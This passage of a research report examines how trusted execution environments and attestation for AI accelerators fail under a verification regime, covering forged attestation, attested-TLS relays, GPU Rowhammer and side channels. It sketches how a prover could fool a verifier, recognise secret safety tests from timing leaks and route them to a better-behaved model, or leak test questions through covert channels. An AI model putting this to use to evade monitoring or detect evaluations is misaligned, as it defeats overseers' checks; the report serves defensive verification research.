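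Chuang and colleagues tested the forged reports on live services. BuilderNet, which helps assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, relies on TDX to keep its operators honest. The team showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and profit by trading ahead of users without detection.

They also tested dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX. Two of the applications, one for programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, also required NVIDIA attestation. The team ran both with no TEE protection and still passed attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer.

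This did not require breaking the GPU. Its report was authentic and correctly described a protected GPU with approved firmware, but the report was not bound to the machine that presented it. Normally the confidential virtual machine supplies that link, and its own attestation shows that its checking software is genuine. Once an attacker can forge that attestation, an ordinary program can pose as the virtual machine and present a report from a GPU in another computer as local. A nonce would not help, because the program can forward it to that computer.

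A prover could use this to present an idle GPU's attestation as evidence for work that runs on an unprotected GPU. A verifier who keeps a register of GPU identities might catch the same GPU's attestation being used for two jobs at once, but the register would not show whether that GPU was doing the job claimed for it.

Even if attestation keys were better protected, attackers could still steal other secrets from an enclave. Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential contracts, gives all its participating servers the same master key and keeps it in their enclaves. Chuang and colleagues extracted one server's private key directly from the application's enclave, without touching Intel's signing system, and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the confidential data of the entire network. Similarly, if a verifier loaded the same secret test questions into every enclave, compromising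 one enclave could reveal the questions used in all of them.

### What happened to the argument from difficulty

Operators of TEE-based services had often played down physical attacks as feasible only for well-equipped laboratories. Chuang and colleagues report that the equipment is usually estimated to cost about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000 and say a hobbyist could do the same.

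The higher figure, $170,000, is the price of one commercial analyser that Lee and colleagues found on sale when they surveyed the market in 2019. It was not a minimum, because the survey also lists two analysers for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month, and $170,000 would have rented either for at least 21 months. The equipment was also for a different attack on different memory. The cost did fall, but comparing the two figures directly overstates the drop.

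DDRop's parts cost less than $200, excluding research and assembly. The research is a bigger obstacle than the price, because each team had to work out how the processor and its memory behave before it could exploit them. But later attackers don't have to repeat that work. De Meulemeester and colleagues have published their designs and software, and they say someone can install the device in minutes.

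For a cloud customer, the low cost means that even a single dishonest technician is a possible attacker. The low cost matters less to a verifier, because even $170,000 would not have deterred a state or a company with thousands of accelerators. A verifier should therefore not assume that such attacks are too difficult, and had little reason to assume so even before 2025.

### "Outside the threat model"

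Intel and AMD did not dispute the findings. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its memory encryption does not protect against physical attacks of this kind and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. After DDRop, both companies repeated that their protections do not cover such attacks.

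Intel and AMD had documented these limits in advance. Intel cites its own 2021 paper, and AMD cites a table in its technical description of SEV-SNP. In a more explicit 2026 paper, Intel promises only partial confidentiality against physical attacks, with no protection from replay and, in the default mode, no integrity. "Partial" means that the encryption protects data from someone who sees the ciphertext only once, for example by stealing a memory module, but not from someone who watches it change.

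The exclusion still suits a cloud customer who worries mainly about other tenants or remote hackers. It is harder to defend when vendors and cloud companies sell the technology as protection from the provider. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who could get such access even if the provider's management intends no harm, including rogue contractors, suppliers who tamper with modules in transit, and authorities who compel the provider to cooperate.

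Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. A cloud customer can at least ask the provider, read its audits and choose another if the answers are poor. Intel adds that owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold. This helps a customer who trusts the owner, but in a verification regime it would only confirm that the suspect controls the machine.

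Blockchain services are the closest existing parallel to the situation of a verifier whose suspect owns the building, because many of them let anyone join with a machine in any location if its attestation status is trusted. The people who run these machines own the hardware and can profit from cheating. Under those conditions, Chuang and colleagues defeated the protection with equipment that costs less than many laptops. An attestation report from an unguarded server therefore gives a verifier little more assurance than the owner's own claim, unless other evidence supports the report.

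Vendors exclude physical attacks partly because of technical limits and partly as a product decision. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, AMD has announced tamper-resistant versions of a different chip family for customers such as defence contractors. These versions add a second layer of silicon to detect physical attacks, and samples are due in the second half of 2027. That layer protects the chip itself, whereas the 2025 attacks got all the data they needed from the wires outside the processor, without opening it.

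## Why do new breaks keep appearing after each patch?

Intel and AMD declined to fix the memory-probe attacks because those attacks involve physical access. Vendors fix most other breaks, but new ones keep appearing. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 help explain why: a flaw in how AMD servers start up, a flaw in how attested machines set up connections, and a series of attacks on GPU memory. An attacker can carry out all of these without opening the server.

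### Fabricked and the start-up of AMD servers

AMD's SEV-SNP protects confidential virtual machines with a table in main memory that records who may use each part of that memory. The processor checks the table to stop the host from changing a virtual machine's data. A small security processor inside the chip, running AMD-signed firmware, fills in the table when the server starts.

AMD builds its server processors from several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network called Infinity Fabric, which sends each request to memory or to an attached device. The motherboard's start-up firmware sets some of these routes, because the motherboard maker knows which devices the board has. AMD treats this firmware as untrusted, and SEV-SNP does not check its signature.

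*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that exploited this arrangement. Altered start-up firmware left the routes open to change, and the host then diverted the security processor's writes so that they never reached memory. The security processor completed the start-up normally, but the table still held whatever the host had put there.

Controlling the table let the researchers defeat all three security properties. They could switch a virtual machine into debug mode after it had passed attestation, which let the host read and change its memory. They could also give a modified virtual machine the start-up measurement of an approved one, so that AMD's hardware signed a report for software that was not running. This forgery worked every time. On an AI server, a prover could use the same method to run altered software on a genuine, fully attested GPU.

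The attack worked because the security processor's firmware did not check that the routes were locked, and because the network applied device rules to the security processor's memory requests before memory rules. Schlüter and colleagues could not tell whether that order is a hardware error or intentional, and correcting it might require a new generation of processors. They expect a proper lock check and a fresh memory map to be enough to stop the attack.

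AMD's security bulletin of 14 April 2026, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, attributes the flaw to the missing check. Its summary mentions only some products from Zen 5, the generation the researchers tested, but the bulletin lists firmware fixes for server processors as far back as the 7003 series, two generations older. It also gives the minimum firmware version that a patched machine should show in its attestation report, so a verifier can refuse unpatched machines.

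On the 7003 series, however, this version check may not be reliable. AMD derives each attestation key from the firmware version and a secret in the chip, so old firmware should not be able to sign a report as a newer version. The attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* extracted this root secret from a 7003-series processor through legacy AMD firmware. Someone with the secret should be able to compute the key for a patched version and sign reports on a machine that never received the patch.

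This table had been attacked before Fabricked. The 2024 BadRAM attack bypassed it with false memory addresses. In October 2025, AMD fixed a flaw that let an administrator write to the table while the security processor was setting it up, according to *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a notice from the server manufacturer Thomas-Krenn. Then *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) showed that the host could exploit address settings on the same internal network to make the security processor write values the attacker chose. AMD's bulletin on this attack, published in May (AMD, 2026), again attributes the flaw to registers without a lock and warns that an attacker might be able to run code on the security processor itself.

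Each patch closed the attack path that researchers had reported, but AMD continued to let untrusted software configure parts of the machine that the security processor relies on. Other parts of the processor have had flaws too. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues broke the integrity of AMD's confidential virtual machines through the stack engine, a circuit that tracks a program's temporary data.

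### Attested connections that end at the wrong machine

A verifier who contacts an enclave over a network needs to know that the encrypted connection ends inside that enclave. Attested TLS is meant to ensure this by combining attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. Several products generate the attestation evidence during the handshake and include in it a value from the connection, which is supposed to stop anyone from using the evidence for another connection.

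*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, covers seven ways of making this link. Four use a single value, which is one of two random numbers from the client, a value computed early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combine these values. The team analysed all seven with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks, and found that each allows relay attacks, in which a client accepts evidence from a different machine.

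Suppose a verifier wants to send secret test questions to an enclave. The prover answers the connection with an ordinary server, forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine enclave elsewhere, and passes back the enclave's evidence. The verifier accepts the evidence and sends the questions, which the prover can now read. The prover can also forward the questions to the enclave, so the verifier gets the answers it expects. The enclave's hardware works correctly, but its evidence proves nothing about the machine at the other end of the verifier's connection.

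In the team's model, the attacker has the private key that the enclave uses for its connections. Software inside the virtual machine normally generates this key, which can leak or be predictable. Sardar and colleagues mention a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could supply poor random numbers while signalling that they were good. The memory-probe attacks have also recovered a similar key from a confidential virtual machine. Genuine attestation evidence can include the public key without showing that only the enclave has the private key.

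This assumption probably explains a disagreement in the literature. *TEE Anchor* classifies designs as robust against relays if the evidence includes the server's certificate, and as weak if it includes only a random number. Sardar and colleagues find both insufficient once the connection key has leaked. They argue that the evidence has to include a secret shared by the two ends of that connection. This is difficult during the handshake because the machine produces its evidence before the two sides have derived the keys that will protect the data.

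The draft therefore recommends attesting after the handshake, over the completed connection. This is a software change, and some developers have already made it. Privasys switched in September 2026. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group archived its vulnerable implementation, and a proposed internet standard was withdrawn a day later. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes another fix, which attests that the server's temporary key was created inside the protected machine and blocks outgoing data until that check succeeds.

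Repairs have not always been final. Oina and Miladinovic announced in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that the Cocos AI software now ties its evidence more closely to each session. Cocos AI published two more advisories, both rated critical, on 16 August 2026. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service vulnerable.

They also compare severity scores on the common ten-point scale. Their main finding scored 7.5 and Fabricked scored 5.9, and they conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is a poor guide for a verifier, because TEE.fail has no score even though it yielded a key for forging reports.

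*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a response from Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, accepts the finding but objects that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. This is correct, and it makes the flaw easier to fix. But even a well-designed connection does not show who holds the machine. *TEE Anchor* would have an organisation vouch for the machines it holds, which does not help a verifier who suspects that organisation.

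### Flipped bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. When a program accesses one row of cells rapidly, it can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and change bits it has no permission to write. Researchers discovered this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago. GPU memory seemed much less exposed until 2025.

*GPUHammer* (2025), from the University of Toronto, reported eight flipped bits on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 graphics memory. Changing even one bit in a model's weights can ruin its output, if it is the right bit. In the team's demonstration, a model's accuracy fell from 80% to less than 1% (The Hacker News, 2025). NVIDIA recommended switching on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data so the memory system can repair errors.

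*GPUBreach* (2026) went further on the same model of card. Its attack flips bits in the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. This let an ordinary user read and write all of the GPU's memory, then take over the whole computer. Two other teams achieved similar results at about the same time. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes a report that one of their attacks, GeForge, gave full control of a computer with an RTX 3060. ECC was off in the *GPUBreach* experiments. Some users leave it off because it can slow the card by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory.

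*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) showed that ECC was not a sufficient defence either. Its attack accessed memory more intensively and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), at least 95 times the highest earlier result on a GPU.

ECC on these cards can correct one wrong bit in a small group and detect two. With three or more, it may change the data to another wrong value without reporting an error. With ECC off, the team counted 387 groups with two flipped bits and two groups with three across the four cards. The A5000 accounted for most of them.

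The team attacked only the A6000 with ECC enabled, because the other three cards were rented and the provider did not let customers enable ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes full control with ECC enabled on all four cards, which goes further than the experiments did. On the A6000, the attack gave an unprivileged program full control of the host, and it crashed the GPU about once an hour. ECC could miss a triple flip, and after it detected a double flip, the GPU briefly kept running, long enough for the attacker to use the corrupted data.

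According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources among research institutions, NVIDIA advises customers to monitor memory errors, use its data-centre products where they need higher assurance, and combine ECC with an IOMMU. An IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can access. NVIDIA acknowledges that a driver update alone cannot fully solve the problem, but says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated takeover of the host. However, Lin and colleagues report that their triple-flip attack succeeded with the IOMMU enabled, although their double-flip attack required it to be off.

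### What the GPU tests say about data-centre chips

The large AI accelerators discussed so far use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips in the same package as the processor. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100 with HBM2e memory. Lin and colleagues found none on an A30 with HBM2, or on several cards with other types of memory, including the A10, L4, L40 and RTX 4090.

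These results are encouraging but do not settle the question for a verifier. Both HBM cards are from the generation before Hopper, so the tests did not cover a GPU running in protected mode. Lin and colleagues say that some of the cards without flips may not be vulnerable, but that the attack may also have failed because it was badly matched to the memory's built-in defences. *GPUBreach* notes that NVIDIA's advice covers several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell. Newer HBM3 chips correct some errors internally, which hides single flips from an attacker, but Lin and colleagues expect these chips to remain vulnerable to multiple flips.

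As published, the attacks would give a prover little, because they end with control of the host, which the prover already has. Flips inside an enclave would be the danger, because data in the GPU's protected memory are unencrypted and a flipped bit would directly change a model's weights or the tables that separate programs from one another. If the approved software lets a prover load its own programs, one of them might use Rowhammer to escape the limits that software sets. The published experiments did not test this on a protected GPU.

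### The breaks compared

The table lists the memory probes for comparison. The Rowhammer attacks ran on GPUs without protected mode, so their entries in the third column give the property that failed on an ordinary GPU.

| Break and date | Access needed | Property that failed | Status of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, July 2025 | Running programs on the GPU | Integrity | ECC stops this version |
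| Memory probes from WireTap to DDRop, autumn 2025 to September 2026 | Physical access and control of the host | Confidentiality, integrity and proof of what runs, depending on the attack | Vendors consider them out of scope; Intel's optional integrity mode blocks part of DDRop |
| AMD memory-table flaw, October 2025 | Control of the host | Integrity | Firmware updates |
| Relay attacks on attested TLS, March 2026 | Control of the connection and a leaked connection key | Proof of what runs, and through it confidentiality | Software redesign; two products still vulnerable in September 2026, according to Sardar and colleagues |
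| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the host and its start-up firmware | Confidentiality, integrity and proof of what runs | Firmware updates for servers since November 2025 |
| GPUBreach, spring 2026 | Running programs on the GPU | Confidentiality and integrity | ECC stops this version |
| BreakFAST, May 2026 | Control of the host | Confidentiality and integrity | Firmware updates |
| Extraction of AMD's root secret, May 2026 | Control of the host | Proof of what runs | Reported to AMD; an update cannot take back a stolen secret |
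| GPUThor, August 2026 | Running programs on the GPU | Confidentiality and integrity | Partial defences; full protection needs new hardware |

### Which causes a patch can remove

The breaks have five main causes, and patches deal well with only some of them.

**The trusted base is large and partly secret.** A patch can fix one mistake, such as the missing check behind Fabricked, but it leaves the trusted computing base as large as before. Outsiders also cannot examine all of it. Schlüter and colleagues had to infer where AMD's security processor sits on the internal network, and they could not study Intel's equivalent checks because Intel keeps them proprietary. Google reviewers considered malicious start-up firmware in their review of Intel's TDX and found no weakness, but they complained about the lack of specifications and source code. The long list of AMD flaws does not show that Intel's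 design is safer, since AMD publishes much more of the material that researchers need to find flaws.

Some new breaks appear because vendors keep old interfaces for compatibility. AMD gives motherboard makers wide freedom to configure the internal network because boards differ. A patch can require the settings to be locked before protection starts, which keeps the flexibility and removes most of the danger. Old firmware is harder to deal with, because releasing a better version does not help if the chip can still be made to run the old one. The attack on AMD's root secret went through a legacy firmware version.

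**Stronger protection reduces speed and capacity.** A patch cannot add the missing replay protection to existing server processors. GPU memory involves a similar trade-off. Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error correction, or memory that counts how often each row is accessed and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Stronger error correction would use more memory and bandwidth than today's ECC, and both fixes generally require new hardware. In the meantime, operators can monitor error counts, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and does not record silent ones.

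Attestation protocols can prove what software a machine is running, and better ones can prevent someone from passing off one machine's evidence as another's within a connection. They cannot establish where the attested machine is, because every value in the exchange can be sent over a network. A verifier needs some physical evidence to establish location.

**Threat models are too narrow for how the hardware is used.** AMD fixed Fabricked but not TEE.fail, because only Fabricked falls within SEV-SNP's stated threat model. A vendor won't patch an attack that it doesn't count as a flaw. To stop such attacks, vendors would have to design products to withstand owners who attack their own machines, or verifiers would have to guard the machines by other means.

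### The case that scrutiny is working

Frequent public breaks can also be a good sign. Researchers found most of these flaws through deliberate study, reported them privately and gave the vendors time to respond. ETH Zurich told AMD about Fabricked on 3 August 2025, and AMD released the first server fix on 26 November, more than four months before it published the bulletin. The analysis of attested TLS led to the withdrawal of a proposed standard before it could spread further. Sardar and colleagues point out that Heartbleed, a notorious 2014 flaw in a widely used TLS library, has the same severity score as their main finding, yet TLS is still the normal way to secure a website. A system without published breaks may have attracted less attention, or may be too closed for outsiders to study.

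This argument is strong for ordinary cloud customers, because public research makes the products they rent safer over time and a large provider has good commercial reasons to install the updates. It is weaker for a verifier, because the owner of the machines may prefer them to stay vulnerable. A verifier can insist on a minimum firmware version, but only after learning that earlier versions are vulnerable.

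Private disclosure makes this delay worse. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that cloud providers, who may be the attackers, must hear about a flaw before their customers do, because the providers install the patches. For Fabricked, 139 days passed between the first server fix and the public bulletin. A prover could have compared the new firmware with the old, worked out what AMD had repaired, and completed a 90-day training run on unpatched machines before the verifier had any reason to object. A regime could shorten this interval by having vendors inform the verifier and the operators at the same time, although a rival state might not trust an American vendor to do so.

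The public record includes only the flaws that somebody chose to report. Small university teams found the ones described here, often with limited documentation and a single test machine. A state that runs its own accelerators could assign a much larger team and thousands of chips to the same task, and it would have no reason to publish the results. A verifier therefore has to plan for breaks it does not know about, even when every machine has the latest patch.

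## What can a host still learn from a sealed accelerator?

A TEE can leak information even if nobody has broken it. The host cannot read the protected memory, but it supplies the chip's electricity, shares hardware with it and carries its encrypted messages. Each of these can become a side channel, an unintended source of information about a computation. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, lists side-channel leakage during text generation among six open problems.

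Information can leak through the readings a chip reports about itself, competition for shared parts, and the size and timing of encrypted traffic.

### Power and temperature readings

Chips and servers report telemetry, such as power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Operators need these readings to prevent overheating and find faults. On an ordinary NVIDIA card, any user can query power and temperature without administrator rights. The sensors measure the whole card, so when several users share it, the readings reflect their combined activity.

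*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) showed that a GPU's power and temperature readings can reveal details of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The attacker in this study is another customer on the same card. The team ran eight public language models on an A40, a data-centre GPU, recorded power and temperature for two minutes at a time, and trained a small neural network to recognise the patterns. Transformers repeat the same kind of block many times, and larger models produced higher, step-like rises in power.

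The trained network identified the correct model family 89% of the time on average. Four of the eight models belonged to one family, so always guessing that family would have been right half the time. Within the two families that the team examined further, the network identified the number of layers or attention heads (parallel units inside each layer) with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy in identifying families stayed at about 89% when the card was also running other work.

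The network only had to choose among models it had already seen, the largest of which had about 3 billion parameters. It could not have identified a secret new model, although the readings might still have given some indication of the model's size. NVIDIA told the team that operators should disable telemetry for more sensitive uses, including confidential computing and cards divided among customers. It also said it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose.

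A study from November 2026 went beyond the model's design to what a user had told it. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, used a model that compresses earlier conversation into a fixed-size internal memory. For each piece of text, the model runs only some of its subnetworks, called experts. The leak has four steps:

1. A user's private text changes the internal memory.
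2. The memory influences which experts the model runs on later, public text.
3. A batch of requests that needs more experts takes longer to finish.
4. The card's power draw stays high for longer.

The model ran in one partition of an A100. The attacker used an account without administrator rights, which could read only the whole card's power, and tried to estimate the ages of 60 fictional authors from these differences. The average error was 7.8 years when the experiment isolated the effect of the internal memory, and 9.6 years in a more realistic service that kept complete conversations. Guessing the median age every time gave an error of 11.3 years, so the realistic attack reduced the error by less than two years. It also needed many repeated requests and calibration on known conversations.

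The same team also tested an attacker with physical access, whose position is closer to that of a data-centre owner. They ran part of a model's arithmetic on a small programmable chip, with the same steps in the same order for every user. For 47 of 64 users, they identified which of four private facts the user's history contained from power measurements alone. Guessing would have succeeded for about 16. Fixed timing is not a complete defence because the numbers being processed still affect the power draw. But the test chip was far simpler than a GPU, and the team averaged many repetitions.

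### Competition for shared parts

When two programs use the same part of a computer, each can slow the other down. One program can learn something about the other by timing its own work, without access to the other's data.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports such a leak in NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, which joins an Arm processor to a Hopper GPU. The hardware counts how often the GPU uses each region of the Arm processor's memory, and the driver moves busy regions to the GPU's own memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a GPU into partitions meant to isolate customers from one another, but on Grace Hopper the partitions share the counters and the driver.

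An attacker in one partition repeatedly caused its own data to move and measured the delays. Activity in another partition changed these delays enough for a classifier to identify which of 20 language models was running, with up to 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when the classifier was trained on one cloud provider's machine and tested on another's, compared with 5% for guessing. The attack also estimated how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. That test covered only 20 prompts on one small model, which handled one request at a time.

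NVIDIA replied that it doesn't consider the leakage a security issue, because it is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. The researchers correctly answer that their attack does not need a shared NVLink connection. But the results fit NVIDIA's description of the leakage as coarse, since the attack revealed which model was running and roughly how much text it processed, but not the text itself.

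Even when each customer has a whole GPU, the GPUs can still share other parts of the server. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) demonstrates a leak between separate GPUs that had no direct link but used the server's main memory through the same memory controller. The attacker timed reads of its own data in main memory, and these reads slowed down while the other GPU was writing there. The delay depended mostly on how many different memory pages the other GPU touched.

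The team tested this on workstation and server cards from two NVIDIA generations. The length of the slowdown tracked the length of a language model's answer. The correlation was 0.99 under favourable conditions, in which the team set the answer lengths and the attacker could tell successive requests apart. Across three larger models, the attack separated the requests in six of nine attempts. When the team left the answer length to the model, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.80.

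Some models refuse dangerous requests in a sentence or two but answer ordinary ones at length, so the attacker could sometimes detect a refusal from the length of the response. The method reached 95.5% accuracy on one small model but was unreliable on another. It failed completely on a third, which answered the dangerous requests at full length.

The leak also depends on how the operator runs the model. It appeared when a model continuously wrote data to main memory, for example because it was too large for the GPU. With a widely used production serving system, which wrote in short bursts, the attacker did no better than chance in any of the four configurations. Switching off the IOMMU removed the signal on the one machine where the team could try it. This is hardly a practical fix, since NVIDIA recommends an IOMMU as a defence against Rowhammer.

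### The size and timing of encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the contents of a message but usually not its length or the time it was sent. The host can measure both in the staging buffer between a confidential virtual machine and its GPU, where it can also see some unencrypted metadata.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, data left a protected GPU in encrypted pieces of about 517 KB. A host that counts these pieces should be able to estimate how much data was transferred. If data enter the GPU in pieces of the same size, the host could also estimate a model's size as its weights load. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 140 GB, which would take about 270,000 pieces. Later, small transfers back to the virtual machine might show how quickly the model is producing text.

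Traffic volume alone can sometimes identify a model. Fu, Liu and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Veiled Pathways, in which a user read a card's reported link traffic to identify the language model running in another partition.

Gu and colleagues found a coarser timing leak in transfers through the control processor. Across 4,394 transfers on a protected H100, transfer size had little effect on the delay up to 256 bytes and a clear effect only at 4,096 bytes. The team did not use the delay to identify a model or recover a user's data.

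*CloakLM* (2026) proposes a defence against the theft of model weights. It excludes timing attacks on shared links because they reveal only coarse properties, such as a model's size or architecture. That is sensible for a company mainly concerned with protecting its weights, but a verifier may need to keep even a single fact secret, such as whether a test is in progress.

### Which results apply to protected GPUs

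These attacks broke confidentiality, in most cases on hardware without NVIDIA's protected mode. None of them altered a computation, forged an attestation report or extracted a model's weights.

| Study | Hardware | Attacker's position | Protected mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | A40 | Another customer on the same card | No; the chip predates it |
| Fu, Liu and colleagues | A100, and a programmable chip | An ordinary account on the host; physical access for the programmable chip | No; the A100 predates it |
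| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Grace Hopper | A customer in another partition | None reported |
| Song and colleagues | RTX 6000 Ada and two Blackwell cards | A customer on another GPU in the same server | None reported |
| Gu and colleagues | H100 | The host, simulated with modified drivers | On |

Protected mode should prevent some of these attacks. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, each protected GPU is assigned as a whole to one confidential virtual machine, so an attacker could not run code in another partition. Song and colleagues found no signal when the victim's data passed through a bounce buffer, and protected GPUs use similar staging buffers. But they tested an unprotected GPU, and NVIDIA's buffers may behave differently.

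An older survey, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), gives similar reasons for doubting that earlier attacks through GPU caches would work on a protected H100. The attacker might not be allowed to reach another GPU's memory, and the H100's larger cache is harder to monitor.

In other respects, a prover has advantages over the attackers in these studies, who were mostly ordinary customers. It controls the host, so it can decide which jobs run side by side and record its own models as often as it likes for comparison. Song and colleagues nearly eliminated their signal by placing the two GPUs' data on different memory controllers, but a prover could keep the data on the same one. It would not need a second GPU, because the team also detected a GPU's memory activity from an ordinary processor.

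Power is the hardest signal to hide from a chip's owner. Even with telemetry disabled, the owner can put a meter on the chip's supply cable. Disabling telemetry, as NVIDIA advises, therefore protects customers from their neighbours much better than from the owner. None of these studies tested how much an owner could learn from the power draw of a GPU in protected mode.

### Who is harmed in verification

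Readings taken while a prover's model runs put its trade secrets at risk only if somebody else receives them. That could be the cloud provider whose machines it rents, or the verifier, if the rules require the prover to hand over power logs. *Energon* suggests that a detailed log could reveal a model's size and structure, which a company might not want a competitor or a rival state to know.

Such details can also help an attacker fool a model. Chaudhuri and colleagues used them to build stand-ins for two image-recognition models, then altered images so that they fooled the stand-ins. About 93% of these images also fooled the originals.

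The verifier's main secret is its test questions. If the prover can recognise a test while it is running, it can try to show the verifier only good behaviour. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In that study, an AI agent followed one of two confidential rules about when to ask for approval before acting. Another program on the same A100 timed its own work while the agent handled a task, and identified the active rule with 94% accuracy. Accuracy was still 89% when both rules led to the same decision, so the method did not depend on differences in the agent's visible behaviour.

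This falls short of recognising a secret test. The attacker knew the task and had already recorded the model handling it under both rules. The probing also roughly tripled the agent's response time, which a verifier might notice. The GPU was not in protected mode, which did not support the timing method as of August 2025. A prover would not have recordings of questions it had never seen, but it could look for general signs of a safety test, such as an unusual number of refusals.

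Suppose a verifier hides 10 test sessions among 10,000, and a prover can classify both tests and ordinary sessions with 94% accuracy. The prover would recognise about 9 of the tests and wrongly flag about 600 ordinary sessions. The false flags would hardly matter if the prover could redirect every flagged session to a better-behaved model. Working attestation should expose the redirection, but a prover with a stolen attestation key might hide it. Without such a key, the prover could only interrupt the flagged sessions, and a 6% failure rate would look suspicious.

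A prover might also leak data deliberately through a covert channel, a hidden path used to send data past monitored links. In a confidential evaluation, the prover's model handles the verifier's questions inside the enclave, and the prover may have written some of the software around it. That software could vary its memory use so that a program outside the enclave can read the questions from the resulting delays.

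Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent about 8,500 bits per second between partitions in this way, and Song and colleagues reliably sent 20 bits per second between GPUs. Even at the slower rate, sending a 500-character question would take less than four minutes. Neither team reports a test in protected mode, but a verifier should still check what the approved software does with the test questions, as well as its fingerprint.

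### When a leak is also evidence

The power reading that exposes a model's design can also help a verifier judge whether a chip is idle, answering users or training. If operators disable telemetry, both prying neighbours and the verifier lose a source of information. Linux has already restricted access to processor power readings, after an attack called PLATYPUS used them to recover encryption keys, as Fu, Liu and colleagues recount.

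Switching off the chip's readings is usually a good trade-off for a cloud customer. Under verification, it favours the prover, who can still measure the machine with its own instruments while the verifier loses the readings. A prover could also cite security advice to make switching them off look respectable.

A regime could instead ask for less detailed readings. The age estimates on the A100 relied on differences of about one second, which an hourly average would hide. Hourly averages could still show whether a chip was busy, but they would be much less useful for telling a permitted job from a forbidden one with similar average power. The detail needed to tell the two jobs apart probably overlaps with the detail that reveals the prover's designs. These studies measured what attackers can learn, so they don't show how much detail would satisfy a verifier without exposing the prover.

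Telemetry also has to reach the verifier unaltered. If the readings pass through the host, the prover can replace them, for instance with a recording of an idle chip while the real one is training. Signing the telemetry would prevent such changes in transit. But if the chip signs with its attestation key, a prover who has stolen that key can forge both the attestation report and the readings meant to confirm it. To avoid depending on that key, the verifier needs measurements taken outside the chip with instruments the prover does not control.

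## What can be hardened today, and what needs new hardware?

A verifier can prevent some of the failures described so far by changing which reports it accepts. Preventing others requires protocols, enclosures or processors that are still in development. The measures below are ordered roughly from changes in settings to new hardware.

### Firmware, versions and revocation

According to Intel, whoever verifies an attestation report decides how strict the check is. Intel supplies lists of revoked platform certificates, as its *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* describes, but the verifier has to use them.

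A verifier should check revocation, versions and measurements every time, because a valid signature proves little by itself. The TEE.fail team used a stolen key to sign a report containing nonsensical measurements, and the report still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

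Strict version checks close flaws that vendors have already fixed, such as Fabricked. The main drawback is that firmware updates generally require a restart, which interrupts running work. A prover in the middle of a long training run will therefore ask for a grace period, and the flaw remains usable until that period ends.

The measurements also need to cover everything the host supplies at start-up, including the ACPI tables it gives each confidential virtual machine. These tables describe the hardware and can contain small programs, which the virtual machine's kernel runs. The BadAML attack used these programs to read and change private memory. According to the essay, Intel's TDX can measure the tables if the operator configures it correctly, but Google publishes no signed reference values for them.

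None of this stops the memory probes, which worked on fully updated servers.

### Approved chips in known places

Chuang and colleagues suggest that users keep a list of approved processors that they know to be in secure places, and send secrets only to those. Otherwise, a forger can buy one server, extract its key at home and sign reports that any service will accept. The list makes that key useless, because its certificate identifies a server that nobody has approved.

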